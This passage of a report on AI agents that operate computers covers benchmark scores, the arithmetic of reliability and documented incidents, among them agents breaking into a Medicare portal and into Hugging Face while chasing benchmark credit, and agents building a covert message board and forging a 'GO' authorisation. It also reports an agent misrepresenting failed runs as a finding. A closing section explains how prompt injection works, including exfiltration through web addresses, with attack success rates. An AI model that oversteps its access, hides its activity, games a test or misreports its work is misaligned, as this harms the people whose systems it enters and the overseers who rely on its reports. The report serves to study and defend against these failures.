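The verifier collects every paragraph that contains text, then checks that the first two are double-spaced. It gives the same result whether the agent used a menu, a keyboard shortcut or a script. The agent fails if it changed the spacing on the screen but didn't save the document. But it passes even if it also deleted the third paragraph, because the verifier checks only the first two.

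Even this small verifier is easy to get wrong. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) discusses the same task in OSWorld, where an empty line separates the two paragraphs. An agent can reasonably double-space the empty line or leave it alone. A verifier that compares the file with a single reference answer would reject one of these results, so the code above skips empty lines.

### From 12% to 83%

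When XLANG Lab, a group at the University of Hong Kong, released the OSWorld benchmark in April 2024, the best model completed about 12% of its tasks and people completed about 72%. By July 2025, the best agent, CoAct-1, completed 60.8%. In 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 reached 83.5%, according to *OSWorld 2.0*.

Scores on WebArena rose similarly, from 14.8% for GPT-4o by browsing in 2024 to 73.6% for Alibaba's agent on a corrected version of the test in 2026.

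Problems with the benchmark itself caused some of the early failures. XLANG Lab had spent more than 400 hours checking OSWorld before its release, but over the next 15 months the lab collected about 300 reports of problems from OpenAI, Anthropic and other users. Some websites had started blocking automated visitors, and one had removed the export button that a task depended on. In another task, the setup script pressed the down key eight times to put the cursor on the ninth line, which failed if the word processor was still loading. XLANG Lab had also marked it as impossible to change the background of the code editor VS Code, until models did it by installing an extension.

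Meanwhile, research teams were altering their own copies of the tasks, sometimes to get higher scores, so published results were becoming hard to compare. About ten people spent two months on repairs, mostly to the verifiers, and released the repaired version as OSWorld-Verified in July 2025. XLANG Lab also began running other teams' agents on its own cloud machines to test them all under the same conditions.

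The 72% human score comes from the original study, before these repairs, so it isn't precisely comparable with Opus 4.8's 83.5%. OSWorld-Verified no longer separates strong agents well, since several leading models and the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B all score between 79% and 83%.

### Tasks that take a person an hour or more

A typical OSWorld task takes a person about two minutes. XLANG Lab and its partners built OSWorld 2.0 to test longer tasks. In one, the agent has to submit an expense claim for a trip. It reads a guide to find the right account codes, collects receipts from an email inbox, matches them with charges in a bank account, and takes the employee's details from an earlier report. While it works, a new email arrives that changes the claim. The records also contain an inconsistency that the agent can resolve only by asking the user, a role played by another model.

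The benchmark has 108 such workflows, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. It includes self-hosted versions of 31 websites, so the pages don't change between tests. Small teams of trained annotators wrote about 90% of the tasks after studying the software through tutorials and documentation. The tasks are therefore more realistic than OSWorld's, but most aren't taken directly from professionals' work.

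Tasks have an average of about 27 checks, most of which examine files or the state of an application. When a program can't easily judge the result, such as whether an edited image meets the visual requirements, a model answers a list of yes-or-no questions. These answers make up 11.5% of the total score. The team also had people and several agents attempt the tasks, partly to find ways of passing without doing the work. For example, if the checks cover only the stops on a walking route, an agent could pass with a driving route.

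OSWorld 2.0 reports two scores. Binary completion is the share of tasks in which every check passed. The partial score is the average share of checks passed per task, with some checks weighted more than others, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the results. Separate checks for harmful side effects don't count toward either score.

These first results are from the June 2026 release, with a limit of 500 steps. The last column divides the cost per task by the completion rate.

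| Model | Actions per step | Binary | Partial | Steps per task | Cost per task | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Several | 20.6% | 54.8% | 103 | $72 | $350 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | One | 18.5% | 49.3% | 191 | $76 | $410 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Several | 18.2% | 48.9% | 161 | $34 | $185 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One | 13.9% | 49.1% | 318 | $36 | $260 |
| GPT-5.5 | Several | 13.0% | 49.5% | 95 | $26 | $195 |
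| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | One | 8.3% | 41.5% | 253 | $22 | $270 |
| MiniMax M3 | One | 4.6% | 22.3% | 327 | $2 | $50 |

MiniMax M3 has a low cost in the last column, but it completed only about five tasks, probably among the easiest. The column also excludes the cost of checking which tasks an agent completed.

### Batching, step limits and tokens

Batching nearly halved the number of steps Opus 4.8 needed, but it hardly reduced the cost because the model made 482 tool calls per task instead of 191. Opus 4.8 completed about two more of the 108 tasks with batching, which could easily be chance. Opus 4.7 completed between four and five more, but its partial score stayed the same. Batching probably helps with long tasks, though these results are weak evidence for it.

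The step limit can change which model appears to be better. With one action per step, Opus 4.7 completed 4.6% of the tasks within 150 steps, 13.0% within 300 and 13.9% within 500. GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% at all three limits, so it looks almost three times as good as Opus 4.7 at 150 steps and about equal at 500.

Opus 4.8 with batching completed 1.6 times as many tasks as GPT-5.5 but wrote six times as many tokens, about 224,000 per task compared with about 37,000. These are different models, so the extra tokens may not explain the whole difference in completion. Results for one model at different effort settings are more informative. Snorkel AI, which helped to build the benchmark, lists two sets of results for Claude Opus 5 on its *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard. The model completed 18.8% and 22.3% of the tasks at the lowest effort setting, and 31.4% and 44.3% at the highest.

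### Long tasks and hidden state

Completion rates fell as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed between 20% and 24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model in this comparison completed more than 10% of tasks that take between 137 and 163 minutes, or any that take longer.

Short tasks could be hard for agents too. OSWorld 2.0 classed a task as easy if five models had an average partial score above 70%, and hard if the average was below 30%. Of the tasks that people can do within half an hour, only 11% were easy and 44% were hard, though these percentages are rough because few of the tasks are that short. Some short tasks are hard because they need quick reactions, such as closing a pop-up that keeps moving.

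The agents scored lowest on tasks that depend on hidden state, meaning information that the instruction doesn't give and that the agent has to find, remember or keep up to date. In the purchase-order task, a chat message changes one of the rules while the agent is reading another request, and a later message changes the budget and the permitted suppliers. Agents often kept following the rules they had read first. In a visa application task with missing financial evidence, agents in the weaker attempts submitted an incomplete form instead of asking the user for the documents.

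Agents also lost information they had already found. In the expense claim, Opus 4.7 collected much of the evidence correctly, but it kept the details only in its context, and some of the daily allowances and attachments were wrong when it submitted the form.

### Scores in December 2026

Scores on OSWorld 2.0 have risen quickly since June, but many published scores come from different versions of the test. An August release changed some of the tasks and grading. OpenAI and Google report results on the offline set, a subset of the August tasks that works without internet access. According to Steel.dev, a site that tracks benchmark results, Anthropic modified both the tasks and the grading when it tested Claude Fable 5.1.

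| System | Source of the result | Release and tasks | Binary | Partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Benchmark team | June, full set | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, higher entry | Snorkel AI's leaderboard | Unclear | 44.3% | 77.7% |
| Claude Opus 5, lower entry | Snorkel AI's leaderboard | Unclear | 31.4% | 68.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Benchmark team | August, offline set | – | 70.2% |
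| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | August, modified | 41.7% | 77.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | August | 32.0% | 66.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | August, offline set | – | 72.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | August, offline set | – | 69.2% |

The partial scores for Claude Opus 5 alone range from 68.3% to 77.7%. That range is about as wide as the one across all the newer models in the table, so the table can't show which of them is best. Even on the offline set, OpenAI reports its best result across effort settings, while Google reports the best of three runs. In early December, Snorkel AI's leaderboard had no results for more recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

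The rise since June is much larger than these inconsistencies. Even the lower entry for Opus 5 is more than ten percentage points above Opus 4.8 on both scores.

A partial score of 77.7% and a binary score of 44.3% can describe the same attempts. If $B$ is the binary score, $P$ the partial score and $u$ the average share of checks passed on unfinished tasks, then

$$P = B + (1 - B)\,u, \qquad u = \frac{0.777 - 0.443}{1 - 0.443} \approx 0.60.$$

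Out of 100 tasks, Opus 5 would finish about 44. On the other 56, it would pass an average of 60% of the checks, or roughly 16 out of 27. The same calculation gives 43% for Opus 4.8 in June. Newer agents therefore finish more tasks and get further on the ones they don't finish.

Which score matters more depends on how easily someone can finish the work. A report that lacks one chart may be nearly as useful as a finished one, but an accounts department may reject a whole expense claim because one account code is wrong.

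### How small error rates add up

The calculation for the 200 supplier records also applies to the steps of a long task. If steps are independent and a single wrong one ruins the task, an agent that gets each step right with probability $p$ completes $n$ steps with probability $p^n$. With 99% reliability per step,

$$0.99^{30} \approx 74\%, \qquad 0.99^{318} \approx 4\%.$$

The original OSWorld averages about 30 steps per task, while Opus 4.7 averages 318 on OSWorld 2.0 with one action per step. An agent that is equally reliable at each step on both benchmarks could therefore do well on the first and very badly on the second.

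The formula accounts for much of the difference between Opus 4.8's scores on the two benchmarks. Its score of 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified corresponds to about 99.4% reliability per step, assuming 30 steps per task. At that rate, it would complete 32% of tasks with 191 steps, its average on OSWorld 2.0 with one action per step. It actually completed 18.5%, so the individual steps were probably harder as well.

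But steps aren't independent, because mistakes tend to cluster in particular tasks. Suppose an agent makes no mistakes on half of its tasks and gets 98% of the steps right on the other half. It still gets 99% of steps right on average, but it completes about 50% of tasks with 318 steps, rather than the 4% it would complete if its mistakes were independent. Failed checks in OSWorld 2.0 cluster in the same way. Opus 5 completed 44.3% of the tasks, but it would have completed only about 0.1% if it had a 77.7% chance of passing each of 27 checks independently.

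A wrong step also doesn't always ruin the task, because the agent may notice the mistake and repair it. If an agent gets 99% of its steps right and repairs half of its mistakes, only 0.5% of its steps leave a mistake unrepaired, and it completes about 20% of 318-step tasks. If it repairs nine out of ten mistakes, it completes about 73%, the same as an agent that makes a tenth as many mistakes and repairs none.

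The models in the first OSWorld 2.0 tests spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from mistakes and repairing them, according to the team's analysis. In some attempts, an agent noticed a problem in its work and submitted the work anyway.

The formula also doesn't account for necessary steps that an agent omits. If the agent doesn't open the message that changes the budget, every step it takes may be correct for the old budget, but the task still fails.

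### Professional and freelance work

Agents' Last Exam tests longer professional tasks whose results can be verified. Agents may use commands, code, files and APIs as well as the screen, and graphical software is the main tool in only 34% of the public tasks. The best score was 26.2% in July 2026, according to Steelman Labs. By early December, the pass rates Snorkel AI listed for version 1.1 were 47.5% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 46.9% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 46.7% for Qwen 4. In September, OpenAI had reported 59.3% for the older GPT-6 Astra, but its table doesn't give the benchmark version or the kind of score, so the figures may not be comparable.

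The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects, including architecture, video editing, data analysis and web apps. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with a paid professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects in which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good. The best rate at the benchmark's release was 2.5%, according to Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which also reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

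In October, Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). A manager would still have rejected the work on every task or sent it back for revision.

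In some of these failures, the agents could use the software but made poor decisions about the work. In a pilot experiment, Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch's graphics but produced a chart with far too much information.

Epoch AI had also removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first try. The organisation now partly automates that task, and the 65% average excludes it.

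Epoch AI repeated the test in November with six newer models, and none met its standard for employees (Hong, 2026). The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch AI's general index of model capabilities. The standard is one organisation's, and an employer with more routine work might have found more tasks it could give the models.

### "Solved" or "far from solved"

Judged by OSWorld-Verified alone, computer use looks largely solved. Several models score above the human baseline, even allowing for the doubt about that baseline, on tasks that cover ordinary work in browsers, documents and spreadsheets.

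Steelman Labs argued the opposite in July 2026, when the best scores were 20.6% on OSWorld 2.0 and 26.2% on Agents' Last Exam. It described agents as unreliable, slow and expensive, and called using larger models and more tokens "a dead end". By December the best listed score had more than doubled on OSWorld 2.0 and nearly doubled on Agents' Last Exam, though the test versions may differ. The models that achieved these scores were general models that still worked in a loop of observations and tool calls. Steelman Labs' prediction looks wrong so far, at least for tasks that don't need quick reactions.

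Agents have also become faster and cheaper. In OpenAI's simulations on the offline set, GPT-6 Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both are below the human median of 1.6 hours, although that figure covers the full set. Simular, another contributor to the benchmark, reports that its agent Sai completes 28.3% of tasks and costs $15.70 per task attempted. That is about $56 per completed task, compared with about $350 for Opus 4.8 in June.

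The strongest argument against calling computer use solved is still that agents are unreliable. Short tasks with clear instructions are close to solved, because agents complete most of them and a person can quickly check the results. Agents are further from solving tasks that take a person an hour or more. The best agent on the leaderboard would probably complete four or five out of ten tasks like those in OSWorld 2.0, and the user would have to check all ten to find out which.

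## What an agent on a computer can reach, and the harm it has done

When an agent botches an expense claim, the user mostly loses time. An agent can also damage things unrelated to its task, and how much damage it can do depends on what it can reach. A fixed set of tools limits its reach in advance, as with the agent that could only look up orders. An agent with a screen or a shell can do whatever the user's account, saved logins and network allow, and few people have ever checked what that includes.

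### Where the reach comes from

Much of what an agent can reach is on websites where the user is already logged in. After the user logs in, the website stores a small piece of data called a cookie in the browser and treats later requests that carry the cookie as the user's own. An agent in the same browser can therefore read the user's mail or send a message in the user's name without knowing the password. The expense claim task in OSWorld 2.0 involves looking up charges in a bank account, and at a real bank the same login may also allow transfers.

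Keys and passwords saved in files extend an agent's reach beyond the browser. Programmers often keep the key to a paid service in a settings file next to their code. An agent fixing a bug in the code can read that file, and anyone with the key can usually use the service from any machine, at the owner's expense.

An agent needs network access to fetch a document, but the same connection usually lets it send one. On an office network, it may also reach shared drives and internal websites that don't require a password because their owners assumed only employees could connect.

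An agent that can install or write software isn't limited to the programs already on the computer. If none of them converts video, the agent can download a converter or write one. Removing a program therefore doesn't reliably stop the agent from doing what that program did.

Some of an agent's work continues when nobody is watching. If a user wants sales figures every morning, the agent can schedule a script to email the figures at seven. The script keeps running after the conversation ends, and keeps sending the figures even if a recipient has left the company. Agents can also keep working while they wait for an answer. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can do this in Codex, asking a question and continuing with whatever doesn't depend on the reply. If the user never replies, it proceeds on sensible assumptions where appropriate but holds back on consequential decisions.

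An agent may also be able to start other agents. To compare 40 suppliers, it could assign ten to each of four subagents. They may have the same logins as the first agent, but they get only the information it gives them. If the user said not to contact the suppliers and the first agent doesn't pass that instruction on, a subagent may email all ten on its list.

### How permissions combine

Two permissions that look harmless separately can allow something that nobody meant to allow:

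| One permission | Another permission | Together |
|---|---|---|
| Read the user's files | Post on a public website | Publish a private document |
| Read the user's email | Ask a website to reset a password | Take over the user's account on that website |
| Write to a shared folder | Read from the same folder | Exchange messages with other agents that use it |

Checking permissions one at a time misses these combinations, and their number grows quickly as permissions are added. An agent with $n$ permissions has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so 20 permissions make 190 pairs. Some combinations need three or more permissions.

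The last row of the table describes an incident at OpenAI. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company ran agents in sandboxes, many of them without internet access or any approved way to communicate with each other. The agents still needed to install software, so OpenAI gave them access to an internal package manager, a service that stores and supplies programs. Agents found that they could leave files there for other agents to read, and they used it to communicate.

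OpenAI had given the agents access to the package manager, and had given the package manager internet access to download software, each for a limited purpose. The agents exploited a flaw to make the package manager send internet requests for them. These permissions wouldn't have been enough without the flaw, but the flaw would have been much less useful if the package manager had been offline.

### Accidents

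An agent with this much reach can do harm by accident, by overstepping its authority to finish its task, or because the person directing it intends harm. An outsider can also cause harm by planting instructions in something the agent reads.

*OSWorld 2.0* includes side-effect checks in some of its tasks to detect accidents. In one task, the agent had to upload a software project to GitLab. It succeeded, but it also uploaded the project's settings file, which contained an API key. Anyone who could see the project could copy the key. Deleting the file wouldn't have been enough, because GitLab keeps earlier versions, so the owner would have had to cancel the key and create a new one.

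In an audio-mixing task, an agent noticed that the disk had only about 398 MB left and downloaded 372 MB of audio anyway. The disk filled up, which could have crashed the system. The agent had all the information it needed to foresee the problem, but it also needed to treat free disk space as something the user cared about, even though the instruction hadn't mentioned it.

These are individual cases, so they show that capable agents have such accidents but not how often.

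### Overreach

An agent overreaches when it crosses a limit because doing so seems to help with the task. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, measures overreach in its catalogue *Documented AI Agent Incidents* by "how far beyond its intended scope the agent knowingly went". The catalogue lists 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent overreached and took steps to hide what it was doing or avoid detection.

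Milder misbehavior also occurs in ordinary office tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 extracted hidden data from inside applications in about 14% of their 216 attempts at OSWorld 2.0 tasks. In another case, an unexpected prompt got in an agent's way, and the agent repeatedly force-quit LibreOffice and ignored its warnings about recovering documents. Those documents might have contained unsaved work, so a careful assistant would have stopped to ask.

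In two incidents in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents went much further and entered other organisations' computers.

### The Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare portal. According to the AI Incident Database, the agent reportedly got past repeated access blocks.

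The agent was an internal OpenAI model in training, without the safeguards of the company's public products. OpenAI told Services Australia, which runs the portal, in an email that the model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. The company found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, or deleted anything. Australian officials also knew of no access to personal Medicare information. The only known harm was to the security of a government server.

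The slow response caused at least as much trouble for OpenAI as the breach itself:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach, after a review of past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff notice the email |
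| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a weakness |
| 23 September | The prime minister discloses the breach at the United Nations |

OpenAI emailed Services Australia about the breach 83 days after it happened, having known about it for at least 29 of those days. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days after the email. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for its handling of the response. The Australian government has since set up a taskforce and plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

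In reviewing its agents' past behaviour, OpenAI also found that they had used two websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, and data from the Census Bureau, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* (2026). OpenAI said that this information was public and that it had found no sign of a break-in at the commission.

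### The Hugging Face incident

The agents that used the package manager as a message board later attacked Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models and datasets. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well several models could exploit software weaknesses. Each task has a secret text, called a flag, that the agent can retrieve only by breaking into a test program. Most of the activity came from one internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

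| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves the first known note for other agents |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet through the package manager |
| 4–8 July | The agents' activity crashes the package manager. OpenAI rebuilds it, which erases the message board, and the agents set up a new one |
| 10 July | An agent finds 14 Hugging Face credentials that people had left exposed online |
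| 11–12 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's servers and collect further credentials |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack |
| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI flags unusual activity |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects the activity to Hugging Face, notifies the company and announces its involvement |

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of one. They obtained a limited amount of private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. Some agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's released models, copied private test data into a public dataset. Agents also took over part of an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its customers' data or its products.

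OpenAI learned late what its agents were doing. Willison (2026) recounts that when Hugging Face announced it had been attacked, it could tell that an AI agent was responsible but didn't know which model. In late May, a team at OpenAI had seen an agent using the message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled the July outage didn't understand how significant this was.

Most of this account comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in how people judge the incident. However, the research groups METR (2026) and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour independently. They found that roughly 1,200 agents OpenAI had meant to keep isolated had used the message board.

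### Why the agents went so far

The agents were trying to cheat on a test. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among these 198. The agents rarely gave up, and some took greater risks the longer they worked.

Most of the agents already had the flag, which they had worked out from material published online. But the benchmark's paper said that the grader also checked whether the agent had used the intended weakness, so they kept looking for a proper solution in Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, so the break-in at Hugging Face could not have improved their scores.

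Some agents recognised that they were exceeding what they were allowed to do. One paused after reasoning that the task didn't permit harm to a real company's systems. Another agent, which had no authority to approve anything, then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first continued, writing "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!" Other agents refused to take part, and a few took destructive action of their own to stop the transfer of private data.

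OpenAI traces some of this to training. During one of the research model's training runs, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and tested the limits of their tools, and the training process rewarded this. OpenAI says this may have made the model more inclined to do the same in the cybersecurity test. The agents probably learned to leave each other messages from training on tasks where OpenAI had allowed them to work together.

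The Medicare breach and the Hugging Face incident mainly involved internal models with fewer safeguards, so they don't show how often an agent that people can buy would behave this way. In ExploitGym, the agents' task was also explicitly to attack software. The Medicare agent's assignment was much closer to ordinary office work, so that breach is more worrying for everyday users, even though it was the smaller incident.

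### Testing whether an agent stays in bounds

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target they had permission to attack. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. A difference this large would be unlikely to occur by chance, even in a small test, so Astra almost certainly behaves better than Sol in this kind of situation.

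The true rate can be above zero even when the score is zero. If an agent goes out of bounds with probability $p$ in each run and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no case in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. This falls below 5% only when $p$ is greater than about $3/n$. Zero cases in 300 runs is therefore compatible with a rate of almost 1%.

Even very low rates of harm matter because companies run agents so often. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review of "billions" of runs. If one run in 100 million led to a break-in, a billion runs would produce about ten.

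The result also covers only one type of situation. On another OpenAI test, which used computer tasks selected to provoke misbehaviour, Astra had bad outcomes in 2.4% of cases and Sol in 22.0%. The ExploitGym agents also reasoned explicitly about how OpenAI would grade them, so a model might stay within its limits partly because it recognises a test.

The harness also matters. In a related evaluation, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal harness and instructions. A rate measured in one harness may therefore be far too high or too low for another.

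Going out of bounds is also easier to define in a cybersecurity test than in an office. The test has an authorised target, and everything else is off limits. A user who asks an agent to "sort out my inbox" hasn't said whether it may delete old messages or unsubscribe from mailing lists. An agent can also do harm while staying within its permissions, as the one that uploaded the API key did.

### Misuse

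The user may also intend the harm. An employee leaving a company could have an agent copy the customer list to a private account. The agent would open the same database and use the same export function as it does for a monthly report. Training an agent to follow its user's intentions more closely reduces accidents and overreach, but here it makes the agent more useful to the employee stealing the list.

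Agents also let one person do more harm. The employee could have copied the customer list by hand, but breaking into dozens of servers normally takes skill and time that few people have. At Hugging Face, agents did it within days without anyone directing them. OpenAI expects that as comparable abilities become more widely available, others will use them for deliberate attacks, and it has Astra refuse some advanced cybersecurity requests. It is harder to make an agent refuse to copy a customer list, because the request can look ordinary.

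## Instructions hidden in what the agent reads

An attacker with no access to the computer can also turn an agent against its user. In a prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page or an email, hoping the agent will follow them.

### Why the model confuses data with instructions

The harness sends the model the user's request, the developer's rules and the text of web pages as one sequence of tokens. It can label each part with its source, but the labels are tokens too. A model learns in training to give the user's words more weight than a web page's, but nothing enforces this the way an operating system enforces file permissions.

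An agent can't ignore every instruction it reads, because some are part of its task. In AutomationBench's Meridian Corp task, for example, the agent was supposed to find and obey a rule in an email, and an attacker's email may look much the same.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues called this problem indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). They showed, on Bing's GPT-4 chat and on code-completion engines, that an attacker could plant text where an application was likely to retrieve it. Most earlier discussion had assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. WebGPT had also read text written by strangers, but an attacker could have done very little with its ten commands.

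When an agent can read many kinds of input, outsiders have many more places to put instructions. Text in an advertisement can appear in a screenshot. White text on a white page is invisible in a screenshot but can still appear in the page's structure. Files, calendar invitations and tool results can also contain text from outsiders.

Tool descriptions can also carry hidden instructions, because each MCP server supplies its own. A hostile server could offer a currency converter whose description includes an instruction to put the contents of a private file in every request. This instruction can influence the model even if the model never calls the converter, because the description is already in the context when the model decides how to use its other tools.

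An injection can also outlast the conversation if the agent saves what it reads to long-term memory. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams attacked agents within a ten-day period in July 2026, and that their methods included poisoned memory. Another of the attacks worked on Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension.

### From a review to a shopping basket

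Suppose a user asks an agent which of three kettles has the best reviews.

1. The agent opens the shop's pages, and the harness adds the reviews to the context.
2. One review contains a sentence addressed to AI assistants, asking them to put that kettle in the shopping basket.
3. The model now has two requests in its context. If it treats the second as part of the job, it writes a click on "Add to basket".
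4. The harness carries out the click, which is correctly formed and within the agent's permissions.

The reviewer didn't have to break into anything, and the user can empty the basket in a second. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a more serious example, in which an email contains hidden instructions for the agent to forward a month of internal messages. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a victim.

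Stealing data this way takes three things: private data the agent can read, untrusted content in its context, and a way to send data out. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". An email assistant has all three by design. In other agents, the way to send data out may not be obvious. An agent can leak text just by opening a web address that contains it, because the owner of the site can read the address.

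Injections that cause other kinds of harm, such as deleting files or buying something, require only that the agent read untrusted content and have permission to act.

### How often fixed attacks succeed

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) also measures whether the agent still finishes the user's task during an attack, because an agent could be safe yet useless if it gave up whenever it read something suspicious.

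The rate depends heavily on the number of attempts. In late 2025, a strong attack from the security firm Gray Swan got through to Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of single attempts, 33.6% of the time within ten attempts and 63% within a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If attempts were independent, the last figure would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.047)^{100} \approx 99\%.$$

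The actual figure is much lower, so some situations must have been much harder to attack than others. An attacker who fails ten times in one of the harder situations may well fail the next ninety times.

Gray Swan builds its current benchmark from attacks that people submitted to public competitions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) describes a competition in which 464 participants made over 271,000 attempts on 13 models in coding, tool-use and screen tasks. An attack counted only if it caused a harmful action and concealed it. Participants could see the whole conversation, which helped them revise their attacks. Every model was vulnerable, and 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. Attacks that beat the most robust models also worked on 44–81% of the other models they were tried on, while attacks that beat weak models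 rarely worked on strong ones.

For the benchmark, Gray Swan selected about 1,800 attacks that worked on several models and replayed them against newer models. The attacks don't adapt to the model under test.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 8.5% |
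| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | – | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | 27.0% |

The GPT figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and the others from Anthropic. The two companies report slightly different sets of attacks. Astra had its safeguards on, while the Claude models ran without their specific protections against injection, so extra filtering for Claude doesn't explain the gap between Fable 5.1 and Astra.

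Even Fable 5.1 was most vulnerable on graphical interfaces, where attacks succeeded within 15 attempts in 4.1% of cases, compared with 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tool use. The difference was far larger in the results VentureBeat reported in February for Claude Opus 4.6. In a constrained coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts. On a graphical interface, 17.8% of attacks succeeded on a single attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts.

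Claude Opus 5.5, released later in September, had results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Google's newer Gemini 4 Carbon also seems hard to attack. PromptArmor says its *FrontierBreach* is the only known benchmark with any successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon, though PromptArmor is a security company promoting its own test.

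### What changes when the attacker adapts

A low score against fixed attacks is weak evidence of how an agent will fare against an attacker who can revise the text after each failure. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) measured the difference on 1,024 browser tasks. It first tried an original injection, then revised the text in response to the agent, for up to 64 attempts in total. The last two columns separate attacks that aim only to change the agent's answer from those that aim to change something in an application.

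| Model | Original attack | After adapting | Change the answer | Change an application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 40.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 81.4% | 28.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% | 86.0% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 83.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% | 97.0% | 91.4% |

Kimi K2 looks safer than Sonnet 5 against the original attacks, but adapted attacks succeed against it about three times as often. In the kettle example, an attacker would have much more success getting Sonnet 5 to recommend the wrong kettle than getting Sonnet 5 to add it to the basket.

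Attacks also work better when they ask for something close to the user's task. If the user wants a meeting at three o'clock, an injection might try to move it to four. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) tested this on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks with tools. Within three attempts, injections with an unrelated, fixed goal succeeded in 2.3% of cases against GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.5% against Claude Opus 5. Injections that aimed for an incorrect version of the user's task succeeded in 32.4% and 7.5%. Those that aimed for a harmful version succeeded much less often, in 5.7% and 2.8%, presumably because the models recognised the harm.

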